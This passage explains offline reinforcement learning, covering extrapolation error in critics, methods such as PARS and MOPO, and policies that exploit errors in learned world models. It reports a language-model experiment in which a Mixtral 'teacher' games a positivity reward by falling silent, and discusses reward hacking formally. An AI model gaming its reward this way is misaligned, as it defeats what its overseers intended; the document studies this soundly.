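Some untried actions lie between recorded ones. If doctors gave doses of 2 and 4 units to similar patients, a dose of 3 is inside the *convex hull* of the data, the smallest region that contains the recorded actions and everything between them. A dose of 8 is outside it. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) argues that actions outside the hull are more dangerous, because ReLU networks continue upward trends there in a straight line and there are no data there to correct the estimates.

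The paper tested this by training critics only on recorded actions and then finding the action with the highest value in each state. Across four datasets, the recorded actions averaged 62–84% of the maximum possible size, while the highest-value actions averaged 95–99%. Layer normalization made almost no difference, with averages of 94–99%.

A bounded prediction can still exceed every value in the data, and even a small excess is enough for the maximum to select the wrong action.

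The proposed method, PARS, adds two changes to TD3+BC with layer normalization. The first multiplies all rewards by a constant such as 100. The critic must then produce much larger differences in value for the same differences in input, and layer normalization prevents it from doing so just by enlarging its internal signals. The critic instead learns to distinguish inputs more finely, so raising the value of a recorded action has less effect on distant actions. In a test on a simple two-dimensional function, predictions outside the data fell relative to those inside as the scale rose from 1 to 100. Without layer normalization, the overestimates remained.

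This explanation assumes positive targets, so that the values of recorded actions rise while those of distant actions stay near their initial value of about zero. If the only reward were −1 for a death, a value near zero would make an untried treatment look better than any recorded one.

The other change in PARS covers that case by training the critic to assign the lowest possible return to actions that the robot cannot perform in any state, typically 100 or 1,000 times beyond its limits. The values must then decrease somewhere between the data and those impossible actions. Placing the penalty closer to the allowed range made performance worse, probably because it also distorted the values of possible actions.

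PARS averaged 81.6 on eight maze datasets, while plain TD3+BC averaged 20.5. Of the two changes, reward scaling also raised IQL's score on one large maze from 45 to 60, but the penalty added almost nothing. This makes sense because IQL never evaluates actions outside the dataset during training.

The paper acknowledges that the downward slope is an assumption about actions with no data. The assumption will be wrong when the best dose is higher than any doctor has tried. An action inside the hull isn't necessarily safe either. For example, it may be fine to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two actions leads straight into it.

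A simpler safeguard is to limit the targets directly. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) clips the next state's value to the range of current values for state-action pairs in the dataset. In the example with actions a and b, that range contains only Q(a), so b can no longer raise the target and the estimate returns to 0. But in a hospital dataset the range would be wide, and an untried treatment for a dying patient could still get the value of the healthiest patient's best recorded treatment.

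### Which method works when

The table shows average scores from the PARS study on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. ReBRAC is a refined version of TD3+BC.

| Task group | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | ReBRAC | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 58.2 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 71.0 | 77.3 |
| Robot hand | 64.7 | 54.0 | 69.3 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
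| Mazes | 20.5 | 40.8 | 50.7 | 60.6 | 81.6 |

The three original methods score almost the same on the walking and running tasks. They differ most in the mazes, where the robot gets a reward only at the goal and values must propagate through many bootstrapping steps. PARS and ReBRAC both use an imitation term like the one in TD3+BC, so TD3+BC's low maze score isn't evidence against imitation terms in general.

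The newest results support the same conclusion. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) kept the basic design of a critic, an actor and an imitation term, but replaced most of the components. It averaged 74.8 across ten groups of tasks from OGBench, a newer and harder robot benchmark, against 52.3 for the next-best method, and came first in eight groups. On six D4RL maze datasets it averaged 90.2, about the same as PARS, which averaged 89.2 on its six mazes outside the hardest "ultra" class.

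Comparisons published in 2026 do not rank the older methods consistently. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared IQL, CQL and TD3+BC and found IQL the most robust. CQL generally performed about as well as IQL and was clearly better in two environments. TD3+BC usually did worse, possibly because its imitation weight had not been adjusted for each environment. But in results that *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) compiled for four tasks in which a robot arm moves two cubes, IQL succeeded 27%, 1%, 0% and 0% of the time. FQL, which keeps its policy close to a generative model of the data, succeeded 61%, 36%, 22% and 5% of the time.

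*RM-VLM* (2026) compared the same two methods on other robot tasks, where the rewards came from a vision-language model and contained labeling errors. FQL succeeded 92% of the time on a closing-and-locking task, compared with 53% for IQL, but IQL did better on both cube tasks. The ranking depended on the task and the rewards, even for one type of object.

Part of the reason is that performance depends on both how a method learns values and how it turns them into a policy. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent analyses in which the second step often limits performance. Choi and colleagues tested that step by pairing different policies with IQL-trained critics. On two expert datasets, weighted imitation kept its high score at a setting where maximizing Q with an imitation term failed, although the settings of the two methods are not directly comparable.

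These results suggest trying weighted imitation first when the data come from competent people who mostly made similar decisions. When the data are more varied, a critic-guided actor with an imitation term can find better actions, including some that fall between the recorded ones. However, this method needs a critic with reliable value estimates and more careful tuning, and both are harder to check without a simulator.

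### When the imitator is uncertain

BCQ and FQL rely on a learned model of the behavior policy because the true policy is unknown. Developers use a similar constraint when they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning and penalize it for departing from the original model, which learned to imitate human text. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this constraint can fail even with an ideal imitator.

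The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(new policy's probability / imitator's probability) over the new policy's actions. If the imitator gives an action a probability of one in a million, a new policy that always takes that action receives a penalty of ln(1,000,000), or about 14 units (called nats), for each such choice. If the imitator gives the action a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite, which rules the action out.

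An imitator with limited data can't be certain that the demonstrator never takes a particular action. Suppose the demonstrator never takes some dangerous action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The imitator still closely matches the demonstrator. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has a penalty of zero, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

The main theorem concerns an imitator that uses Solomonoff's weights. Every program that fits the demonstrator's past behavior has a longer counterpart that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then does whatever earns the most reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the original's weight. As in the lever example, past data cannot change this ratio. Once the event occurs, a reinforcement learner can follow the longer program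 for a total penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

More data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and this happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Changing the penalty doesn't necessarily help either. If the penalty uses total variation distance, another common measure, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even with a perfect imitator.

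The argument matters when the highest-scoring behavior is bad. Cohen and colleagues focus on imperfect reward functions as the cause, but in offline learning, overestimated Q-values can also make bad behavior score highest.

They also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a teacher, and a copy of the original model played the student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. With a total penalty of at most 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the penalty came at the start, and continuing the silence added little to it.

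With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was also often silent. Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even that proportion of real teachers would repeatedly stay silent. GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

The experiment shows that a learner can exploit simple behavior that an imitator fails to rule out. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the most rewarding behavior is generally simple, which the theorem also requires. Mixtral is also only a rough stand-in for an ideal Bayesian imitator.

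Their alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of the most probable explanations of the demonstrator's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of them. If three explanations assign probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0% to an action, the imitator assigns it 0%. The imitator's action probabilities may therefore add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks for help. A large enough set contains the true explanation with high probability, and when it does, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrator itself.

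Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. Several networks trained on the same data might serve as the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the networks may all miss the same possibility. The method also needs a person it can ask for help. On a hospital ward, the system could leave the decision to the doctor, but it would probably do so most often in the unfamiliar cases where advice would be most useful. In theory, requests do become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

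### Warning signs and the problem of tuning

Several signs of extrapolation error are visible without running the policy:

- Q-values exceed what the rewards allow. If no reward is above 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100. In a sepsis problem that gives a single reward of at most 1 at the end of the stay, any value above 1 is an error.
- Q-values keep rising although the returns in the record give no reason for it.
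- The policy chooses actions at the edge of the allowed range, or far from any recorded for similar states.
- Training runs that differ only in their random seed lead to very different policies.

Another sign is a sudden drop in reward that coincides with a jump in estimated value, which can be seen only in a simulator or a live trial. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues saw this happen repeatedly with a simulated robot. Their robot could recover from the error by acting, which an offline learner can't do.

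A low training error does not show that the learned action values are correct. After Q(a) settled at 9.9 instead of 0, the error on the recorded data was exactly zero, and it would also be zero on held-out records of the same kind.

A high value estimate can be just as misleading. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) compared three methods on warehouse data, using a separately trained Q-function to estimate each policy's value. CQL's estimated value was on average 23% better than the baseline, compared with about 10% for BCQ and TD3+BC. But CQL's average immediate reward fell in four of five runs, by as much as 226%, and rose by 17% in the other, while BCQ's changed by no more than about 4% in any run. A good policy can accept lower rewards now for higher ones later, so the two measures don't strictly contradict each other, but such large differences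 between runs are a reason to distrust the 23%.

Settings such as α, τ and the number of training steps are hard to choose from a fixed dataset. In supervised learning, one tries several settings and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data. In offline reinforcement learning, one would compare the returns of the resulting policies, but measuring a return requires running the policy. Estimating it from the dataset requires values for untried actions, so the estimate can contain the same error that the setting was supposed to prevent.

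Choosing the highest of several estimates adds a further bias. Suppose 16 settings lead to equally good policies, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest estimate will be about 9 points too high on average.

An offline policy's performance also depends on when training stops. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of offline policies varied widely across the last ten evaluations of a training run, and across episodes run with the same policy. TD3 trained by interacting with the environment did not show this variation. A user who has only a dataset can't test the policy in the environment, so they can't tell whether they stopped training at a good point.

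Researchers mostly use the simulator to choose settings and checkpoints for benchmarks, which avoids the problem of choosing them from the dataset alone. Tarasov and Katzschmann tried about 600 configurations on six tasks to develop their method, then 16 combinations of two imitation weights to adapt it. On OGBench they chose the weights on one task per environment and reused them on the others, which partially tests whether settings transfer. *Retimed Bellman Flows* reports its own method's score at each run's best checkpoint. *RM-VLM* also selects the best checkpoint but evaluates it again on 200 new attempts. This removes the bias from lucky evaluations but still requires a simulator.

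Someone with only hospital records should therefore expect worse results than the published scores. Without a simulator, it is safer to fix the settings in advance and to choose methods that work across a range of settings, as TD3+BC did for α between 2 and 3 on the walking and running tasks. We don't know whether the same range would work for treating sepsis, because Fujimoto and Gu found it by running the policies on simulated robots.

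## Planning inside a learned world model

A learned world model avoids the feedback loop that can inflate Q-values, because it is trained on recorded next states rather than its own estimates. A wrong prediction about an untried action therefore never becomes a training target for a recorded action. It can still lead to a bad plan later, when a planner searches the model for the best one.

### Fitting the model and searching it

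The first stage fits the model to the recorded transitions. The second stage keeps the model fixed and looks for behavior that scores well in it. A policy can train on the model's rollouts as if they were real experience, or a planner can search for a good sequence of actions whenever it has to act.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a common search method, the *cross-entropy method*. The planner draws action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, uses the model to predict where each one leads, and scores the predicted outcomes. It then fits a new Gaussian to the best-scoring sequences and repeats. After the last round, it executes the average of the best sequences without having scored that average. With 300 sequences per round and 30 rounds, one plan takes 9,000 evaluations. The planner may carry out the whole plan, or only the first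 part before observing the result and planning again.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Picking the plan with the highest predicted score creates the same bias as picking the best of 16 settings by estimated value, but a planner compares far more candidates. Decision theorists call this bias the optimizer's curse. If every plan is worth 50 points and the predictions have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, the highest predicted score averages about 58 among 10 plans, 63 among 100, 66 among 1,000 and 69 among 10,000, although the chosen plan is still worth 50. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the excess as σ√(2 ln N) for N plans whose errors have standard deviation σ. For 10,000 plans, this gives 21 points, compared with an exact figure of 19.

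Here the error only makes the chosen plan turn out worse than predicted, because all the plans were equally good. It does more harm when some plans are worse and the model is less accurate about them. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 plans stay close to the data. Each is worth 60, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The other 100 plans lead into states absent from the data. Each is worth 40, and the errors have a standard deviation of 15. The highest predicted score is about 64 in the first group and 78 in the second, so the planner almost always picks a plan worth 40. If it considered only 10 of the 10,000 plans, drawn at random, it would have a 90% chance of drawing none of the worse ones.

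In practice, errors in plan scores are correlated. An error that raises every plan's score equally doesn't affect the choice, and similar plans tend to share errors, so 9,000 evaluations offer fewer chances to find an inflated score than 9,000 independent ones would. But the cross-entropy method samples each new round of plans near the best-scoring ones so far, so once it finds a region where errors inflate the scores, it samples that region more heavily.

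Jia and colleagues tested a search four times as large on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The larger search found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43 with one world model and rose from 27 to 34 with another, a rise that could be due to chance. The models predict better on PushT, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block into place. On that task, the larger search raised the number of successes from 62 to 70 out of 96 with the first model and from 68 to 70 with the second.

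The usual planning objective does not keep the search near the recorded data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that a planner minimizing the predicted distance to a goal can choose a plan outside the data over a recorded one. The prediction errors that cause this may be so rare among recorded actions that they hardly affect the model's average accuracy.

### A learned version of Doom

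In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration using a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm that favored long survival to train a controller with only 1,088 weights entirely inside the game that the second network generated, before having it play the real game.

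In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball started to form, the controller sometimes made it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the actual game, Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the controller found these tricks easily because it received the model's internal state as an input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

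Their remedy relied on the fact that the model predicts a probability distribution over next frames. A *temperature* τ sets how much randomness goes into drawing a frame from it. At a higher temperature, the imagined fireballs behave less predictably, so it is harder to find a trick that works every time. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each for 100 real games:

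| Temperature τ | Average imagined score | Average real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect imagined scores did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. At τ = 0.10, the model had so little randomness that monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Even a poor controller would have survived in it, so the high imagined scores at that setting did not come purely from exploiting the model.

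If Ha and Schmidhuber had chosen the temperature by imagined score, they would have picked 0.10. They knew 1.15 was the best setting only because they tested the controllers in the real game, which an offline learner cannot do. Too much randomness is also a problem because it makes the imagined game too hard to learn from.

The same problem occurs in much newer systems. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy in a learned version of a battle game with ten heroes. In the real game, the policy's wins, kills and deaths all fell because it was learning to avoid fighting, and no measurement inside the learned game revealed this. The paper then repeatedly retrained the model on the policy's latest real games and limited how far the policy could move from its best earlier version. With these changes, the policy won 70% of its real games on one of the two sides.

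In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm has to pick up a cube. One world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed, and the trained planner exploited this error. A larger search would not have helped, because the model predicted a good outcome for the missed grasp.

### Telling exploitation from other prediction errors

*One-step error* is the error in the predicted next state when the model starts from a real state. *Compounding error* builds up during a rollout because the model takes its own imperfect predictions as input.

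How fast errors compound depends on the system, even when the one-step error is the same. Suppose a model of blood pressure adds an error of 1 mmHg at every step. If earlier errors persist unchanged, the total after 18 steps is 18 mmHg. If each step also amplifies the existing error by 10%, the total is about 46 mmHg. If the patient's body corrects half of any deviation at each step, the error never exceeds 2 mmHg.

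Researchers can measure compounding error without planning by feeding the model recorded actions and comparing its rollout with the recorded states. Singh (2026) did this in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* for a model of an agent moving between two rooms. After 5 steps, the model's error was 7% of the error of a baseline that assumes nothing moves, and after 75 steps it was 19%. The driving model in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* lost useful information faster. A classifier that read a task-relevant signal from the model's internal state had an AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.85 on states based on real observations and 0.71 after 15 imagined steps.

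Model exploitation also requires selection. It can happen in a single step, when the planner picks the one treatment whose effect the model overestimates. But a rollout can drift far from reality without exploitation if all plans drift by a similar amount.

One way to detect exploitation is to measure the gap between predicted and real scores for the chosen plan and for plans of equal length that were not selected for their predicted scores. A much larger gap for the chosen plan points to exploitation. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the percentage of failures in which the chosen plan had a high predicted value and a low real one. Without a comparison to other plans, that percentage may also include plans whose predictions were wrong only because errors compounded over the plan's steps.

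The two problems often reinforce each other. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that the planner's search drives the model into states absent from its training data, where its errors compound. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that longer rollouts make both problems worse and advises against judging a policy by its imagined return alone. The usual remedies are shorter rollouts, penalties for uncertain predictions and retraining on trajectories the planner generates.

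### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give exploitation a formal definition. Let J(π) be the real expected return of a policy π, and let Ĵ(π) be its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In the earlier example, the well-supported plan is worth 60 and the unsupported one 40, but their predicted scores are 64 and 78, so the ranking is reversed. Predictions of 90 and 70 would both be much too high, but they would not count as exploitation because the better plan would still rank first. The case where every plan is worth 50 would not count either, because no plan is worse than another.

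Under this definition, exploitation is practically unavoidable when the set of policies contains an *open subset*, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy that differs from it by small changes in the action probabilities. A model is exploitable on any such set unless the policies have exactly the same ranking in the model as in reality, or all have the same value in one of the two.

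The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose a policy gives fluid with some probability in each of two patient states. In reality, raising the first probability by one percentage point adds 0.02 to the return, and raising the second by the same amount adds 0.01. The model predicts gains of 0.01 and 0.02 instead. Raising the first probability and lowering the second by one point each then increases the real return by 0.01 but reduces the predicted return by 0.01, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair.

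Such a change exists unless the model and reality agree on the exact direction of fastest improvement. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that if the two agree on this direction at every policy in even a small region, they rank all policies identically. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so the values in a small region determine the values everywhere.

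Restricting the search to good policies doesn't help, because the set of policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best also contains an open subset. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies. With a finite list of candidates, a flawed model may rank all of them correctly, but nobody knows a simple general condition that guarantees this. The theorem doesn't imply that a planner will find a reversed pair, or that the reversal will matter.

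The definition closely follows Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of *reward hacking*, in which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show how to turn any case of exploitation into a case of reward hacking. They keep the real environment and give each state and action a new reward, equal to its discounted number of visits under π′ minus its discounted number under π. Under this new reward, π′ scores higher than π, as it did in the flawed model, while under the original reward π scores higher.

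An error in the reward can't always be reproduced by an error in the transition model. Suppose the true reward is 1 only for action A, in any state, and a mistaken reward is 1 only for action B. The two rewards rank the policies "always A" and "always B" in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. No error in the transition model could reverse the ranking under the true reward, because that reward doesn't depend on the state.

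### The safe horizon

An obvious objection is that most of these reversals are harmless. Nobody would care if a model preferred a 50.1% chance of giving fluid to a 50% chance when the real difference in return is one in a million. Bhamidipaty and colleagues accept this and relax the definition. A model is *ε-exploitable* only if both preferences are larger than a tolerance ε:

J(π) − J(π′) > ε and Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) > ε.

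They then calculate how far ahead it is safe to plan. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the model's worst-case error. For each state and action, the error is the *total variation distance* between the predicted and real distributions over next states, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The largest error over all pairs is δ. No reversal above ε is possible if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

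H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Worst-case error δ | Safe effective horizon | Discount γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 11 | about 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | about 0.99 |

To see the formula's worst case, suppose a patient stays in a good state with a reward of 1 at every step. With an effective horizon of 11, the return is 11. If each step carries a 1% risk of falling permanently into a state with no reward, the return is 10, so a model that misses this risk overestimates the return by 1. Now suppose only one of two treatments carries the risk, and the model has them the wrong way round. The safe treatment's return is higher by 1, but the model predicts that it is lower by 1. Both gaps equal the tolerance, and any longer horizon makes them larger than 1, so the formula cannot be improved without further assumptions.

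In the general proof, B is the largest difference between a policy's real and predicted returns. In a reversed pair, the two preferences add up to at most 2B, so if both exceed ε, B must too. The safe horizon is where B reaches ε.

The relaxed definition counts a misranked pair of policies only if the gap between them exceeds ε both in the model and in reality. A model may therefore rank a policy barely above one that is actually much better without the pair being counted. As a result, the loss from following the model's ranking can be close to 2ε even within the safe horizon.

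The tolerance of 1 is also stricter at longer horizons, falling from 9% of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11 to 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the largest possible return, the same bound allows a horizon of about 12 for δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 for δ = 0.0001.

The formula is hard to use mainly because δ is a maximum over all state-action pairs, including those missing from the data. Suppose a model perfectly predicts the outcomes of recorded treatments, but predicts certain recovery for an untried treatment that always kills. Its error on held-out records is 0, but δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 2. Held-out accuracy is an average over recorded pairs only, so it cannot guarantee that any horizon longer than 2 is safe.

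Total variation distance is also a harsh measure, because it doesn't account for how close a wrong prediction is to the true value. If a patient's next blood pressure is certain to be 80 and the model predicts 81 with certainty, the distance is 1, the same as if it had predicted 200. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave the continuous case to future work.

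Planning can still succeed when the horizon exceeds the safe limit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the bound with the largest actual reversals in four small examples with an effective horizon of 10. The bound allowed reversals of 5.6 to 8.8. Two examples had none, and the largest reversals in the other two were 0.66 and 4.35. If a policy rarely reaches the pairs the model gets wrong, its predicted return may be accurate, but confirming this requires checking coverage for that policy.

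Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) say in *RENEW* that, in practice, exploitation is most likely where data are thin. In their example, an agent in a maze model passes through a wall and reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. A person who compares the two rollouts by success may prefer the impossible one, so *RENEW* proposes asking people which rollout looks more physically realistic and using their answers to correct the model.

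### When the scoring is at fault

Even with an accurate model, a planner can also choose bad actions if it scores the predicted outcomes poorly. This is a common problem for *latent* world models, which turn each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predict future embeddings instead of images. The planner receives an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to the embedding of the goal image.

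Vesessook and Yang (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied planners that optimize H steps, carry out only the first K, and then plan again. The usual score measures the distance to the goal at step H, but the planner replans before it gets to that step. If the goal is two steps away and H is 5, going straight there and then waiting scores the same as waiting three steps and then going. A planner that carries out one step at a time could therefore choose to wait every time it plans and never reach the goal.

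Scoring the state at step K instead restored performance on PushT and on a two-room navigation task. Adding up the cost along the way substantially improved results on a wider set of standard tasks. In a deceptive version of the two-room task, planning with the best single-number score succeeded only 26.5% of the time. Planning through intermediate waypoints raised the success rate to between 78.8% and 92.7%. Vesessook and Yang conclude that an offline evaluation can fail because of the planning method even when the learned representation is usable.

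Singh kept a two-room world model fixed and changed only how the planner measured distance. The usual squared distance between embeddings rose with real distance at short range, leveled off at about 80 units and fell beyond 120, so the planner could improve its score by moving away from a distant goal. With this measure, it reached 26% of goals 100 steps away. Estimating positions from the embeddings and using the distance between them raised success to 88%. A measure trained to predict the number of steps between two recorded frames raised it to 98%. This step-based measure estimated straight-line distance less accurately, but it gave higher values to points on the other side of a wall.

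The learned measure did worse with the original developers' version of the model. Planning with it reached 34% of the distant goals, compared with 70% for estimated positions and 14% for the usual measure. This version's imagined embeddings drifted further from real ones, so the learned measure had to extrapolate too. Singh tested only one simple environment, with a single training run for each version of the model.

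Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to planning performance in these tests. With the usual score, the most accurate version, which had a one-step error of 0.116, reached 26% of the distant goals, while a version with an error of 0.829 reached 80%. With the better score, the most accurate version reached 98%.

### Finding the source of a bad plan

A plan can fail because of the search, the model or the scoring rule. Jia and colleagues use the planner's own model to score a task's known solution. If it scores better than everything the planner tried, the search missed it, and more or better-chosen candidates may help. This happened in 29 of 34 failures on PushT with one model and 23 of 28 with another. On Metaworld, the known solution never scored better than the planner's best candidate, so the planner would have rejected it even if the search had found it.

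The next step is to carry out the candidate plans and apply the same scoring rule to the real outcomes. If the ranking becomes much better, the problem was the model's predictions, and if it stays poor, the problem is the scoring rule. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) ran a similar test by replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly.

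| Test | Using predictions | Using real outcomes | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li, maze: regret | 0.61 | 0.06 | Model |
| Zhang and Li, PushT: regret | 0.58 | 0.53 | Scoring |
| Jia and colleagues, Metaworld: AUC | 0.54 | 0.94 | Model |
| Alrasheed and colleagues, Metaworld: success | 40% | 41% | Scoring |

Regret here is 0 if the planner always ranks the best candidate first and 1 if it does no better than a random choice. The AUC measures how well the score separates successful plans from failed ones.

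The Metaworld results differ because the goals were at different distances. Jia and colleagues built tasks short enough for a plan to complete. Alrasheed and colleagues placed the target 20 steps away but let the planner look only 5 steps ahead. When the simulator replaced the learned model, success was 92% for targets 5 steps away and 41% for those 20 steps away, even though the planner scored plans using the true distances of the hand and the objects from the target. A better model would therefore hardly have helped with the distant targets. Getting closer isn't always progress, since a robot hand may first have to move away from the target to position itself for a grasp.

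Jia and colleagues also showed that degrading only the model can change the type of failure. They kept the PushT tasks and the scoring rule the same but stored one model's predictor at lower numerical precision. At full precision, 22% of failures were cases where the planner had tried a plan that scored at least as well as the known solution. That share rose to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits.

When failures come from the model's errors, it can be better to choose actions without it. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved 30 recorded action sequences with similar starting and goal positions. Executing the average of the 30 sequences solved 127 tasks, while using the model to pick one of them solved at most 87. Averaging requires many similar demonstrations, and it failed badly when the robot had to get through a narrow door, because the recorded paths passed through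 the door at different times.

These tests all involve carrying out plans, which is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable in a hospital. With only a fixed dataset, researchers can still check whether the scoring rule separates good recorded outcomes from bad ones, and whether it still does so when applied to the model's predictions for the same recorded actions. Singh found the fault in the distance measure similarly, by comparing embeddings of recorded positions without running a plan. These checks can reveal a bad scoring rule or compounding error but not exploitation, because no planner selected the recorded actions for their high predicted scores.

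## Setting rollout length and uncertainty penalties

Methods that train a policy inside a world model usually guard against the policy exploiting the model's errors by keeping rollouts short, so that errors have little time to compound, and by lowering the reward for steps where the model's estimated uncertainty is high. Choosing the rollout length and the size of the penalty from a fixed dataset is as hard as choosing the settings for Q-learning.

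### Short rollouts from recorded states

Most of these methods build on model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*. MBPO trains an *ensemble*, a group of networks that differ in their random starting weights and in their samples of the training data. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. The algorithm picks a recorded state and runs the current policy for k simulated steps, using a randomly chosen network to generate each step. It then trains an actor and a critic on the results.

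In the sepsis problem, a rollout of five steps predicts the next 20 hours. Rollouts can start at any recorded moment, so they can cover the late part of a stay without the model having to predict the whole stay.

Janner and colleagues prove that the policy's true return is at least the return estimated from such rollouts, minus an error term. Up to a constant factor, that term simplifies to

γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ).

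Here ε_π measures how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error in the states the new policy visits. Longer rollouts shrink the ε_π term and enlarge the ε_m term, so adding a step to a k-step rollout helps as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is 0.05 and 11 steps if it is 0.09, and no rollout helps if it is 0.1 or more.

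Without a measurement of ε_m, the proof must use its worst-case value, which is the error on the old data plus 2ε_π. Each extra step then adds more to the error bound than it can remove, so the best rollout length is zero. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error grew as the policy moved away from the data, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. They could measure this because MBPO was built for a learner that keeps collecting data, which let them run the new policies. Someone with only hospital records can't measure ε_m for a policy nobody has followed.

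Some methods vary the rollout length. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) stops a rollout once the model's uncertainty gets too high, so the length depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to fixed datasets by replacing each predicted reward r with

r − λu(s, a),

where u is an estimate of the model's error and λ is the penalty weight.

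The theory requires u to be at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. Suppose the error is the total variation distance between predicted and real next states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. One wrong prediction can then change the expected value of the next state by at most u/(1 − γ), so a weight of λ = γ/(1 − γ) covers the damage. The penalized return never exceeds the true return, and the learned policy's true return is at least

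(true return of π) − 2λ × (total discounted uncertainty along π's rollouts)

for every policy π. The factor 2 has the same origin as in the bound by Jin and colleagues. If the model is accurate where the behavior policy goes, the learned policy should therefore do about as well as the behavior policy or better.

With γ = 0.99, this weight is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would cancel almost all the reward for a step. The practical version of MOPO is much less strict. It sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, in the units of the state variables. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They chose the weight and rollout length for each dataset by scoring the resulting policies. The weights ranged from 0.5 to 5, and the rollouts lasted one or five steps.

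A predicted standard deviation also reflects real randomness. If a treatment has variable effects, MOPO penalizes it even if thousands of patients received it.

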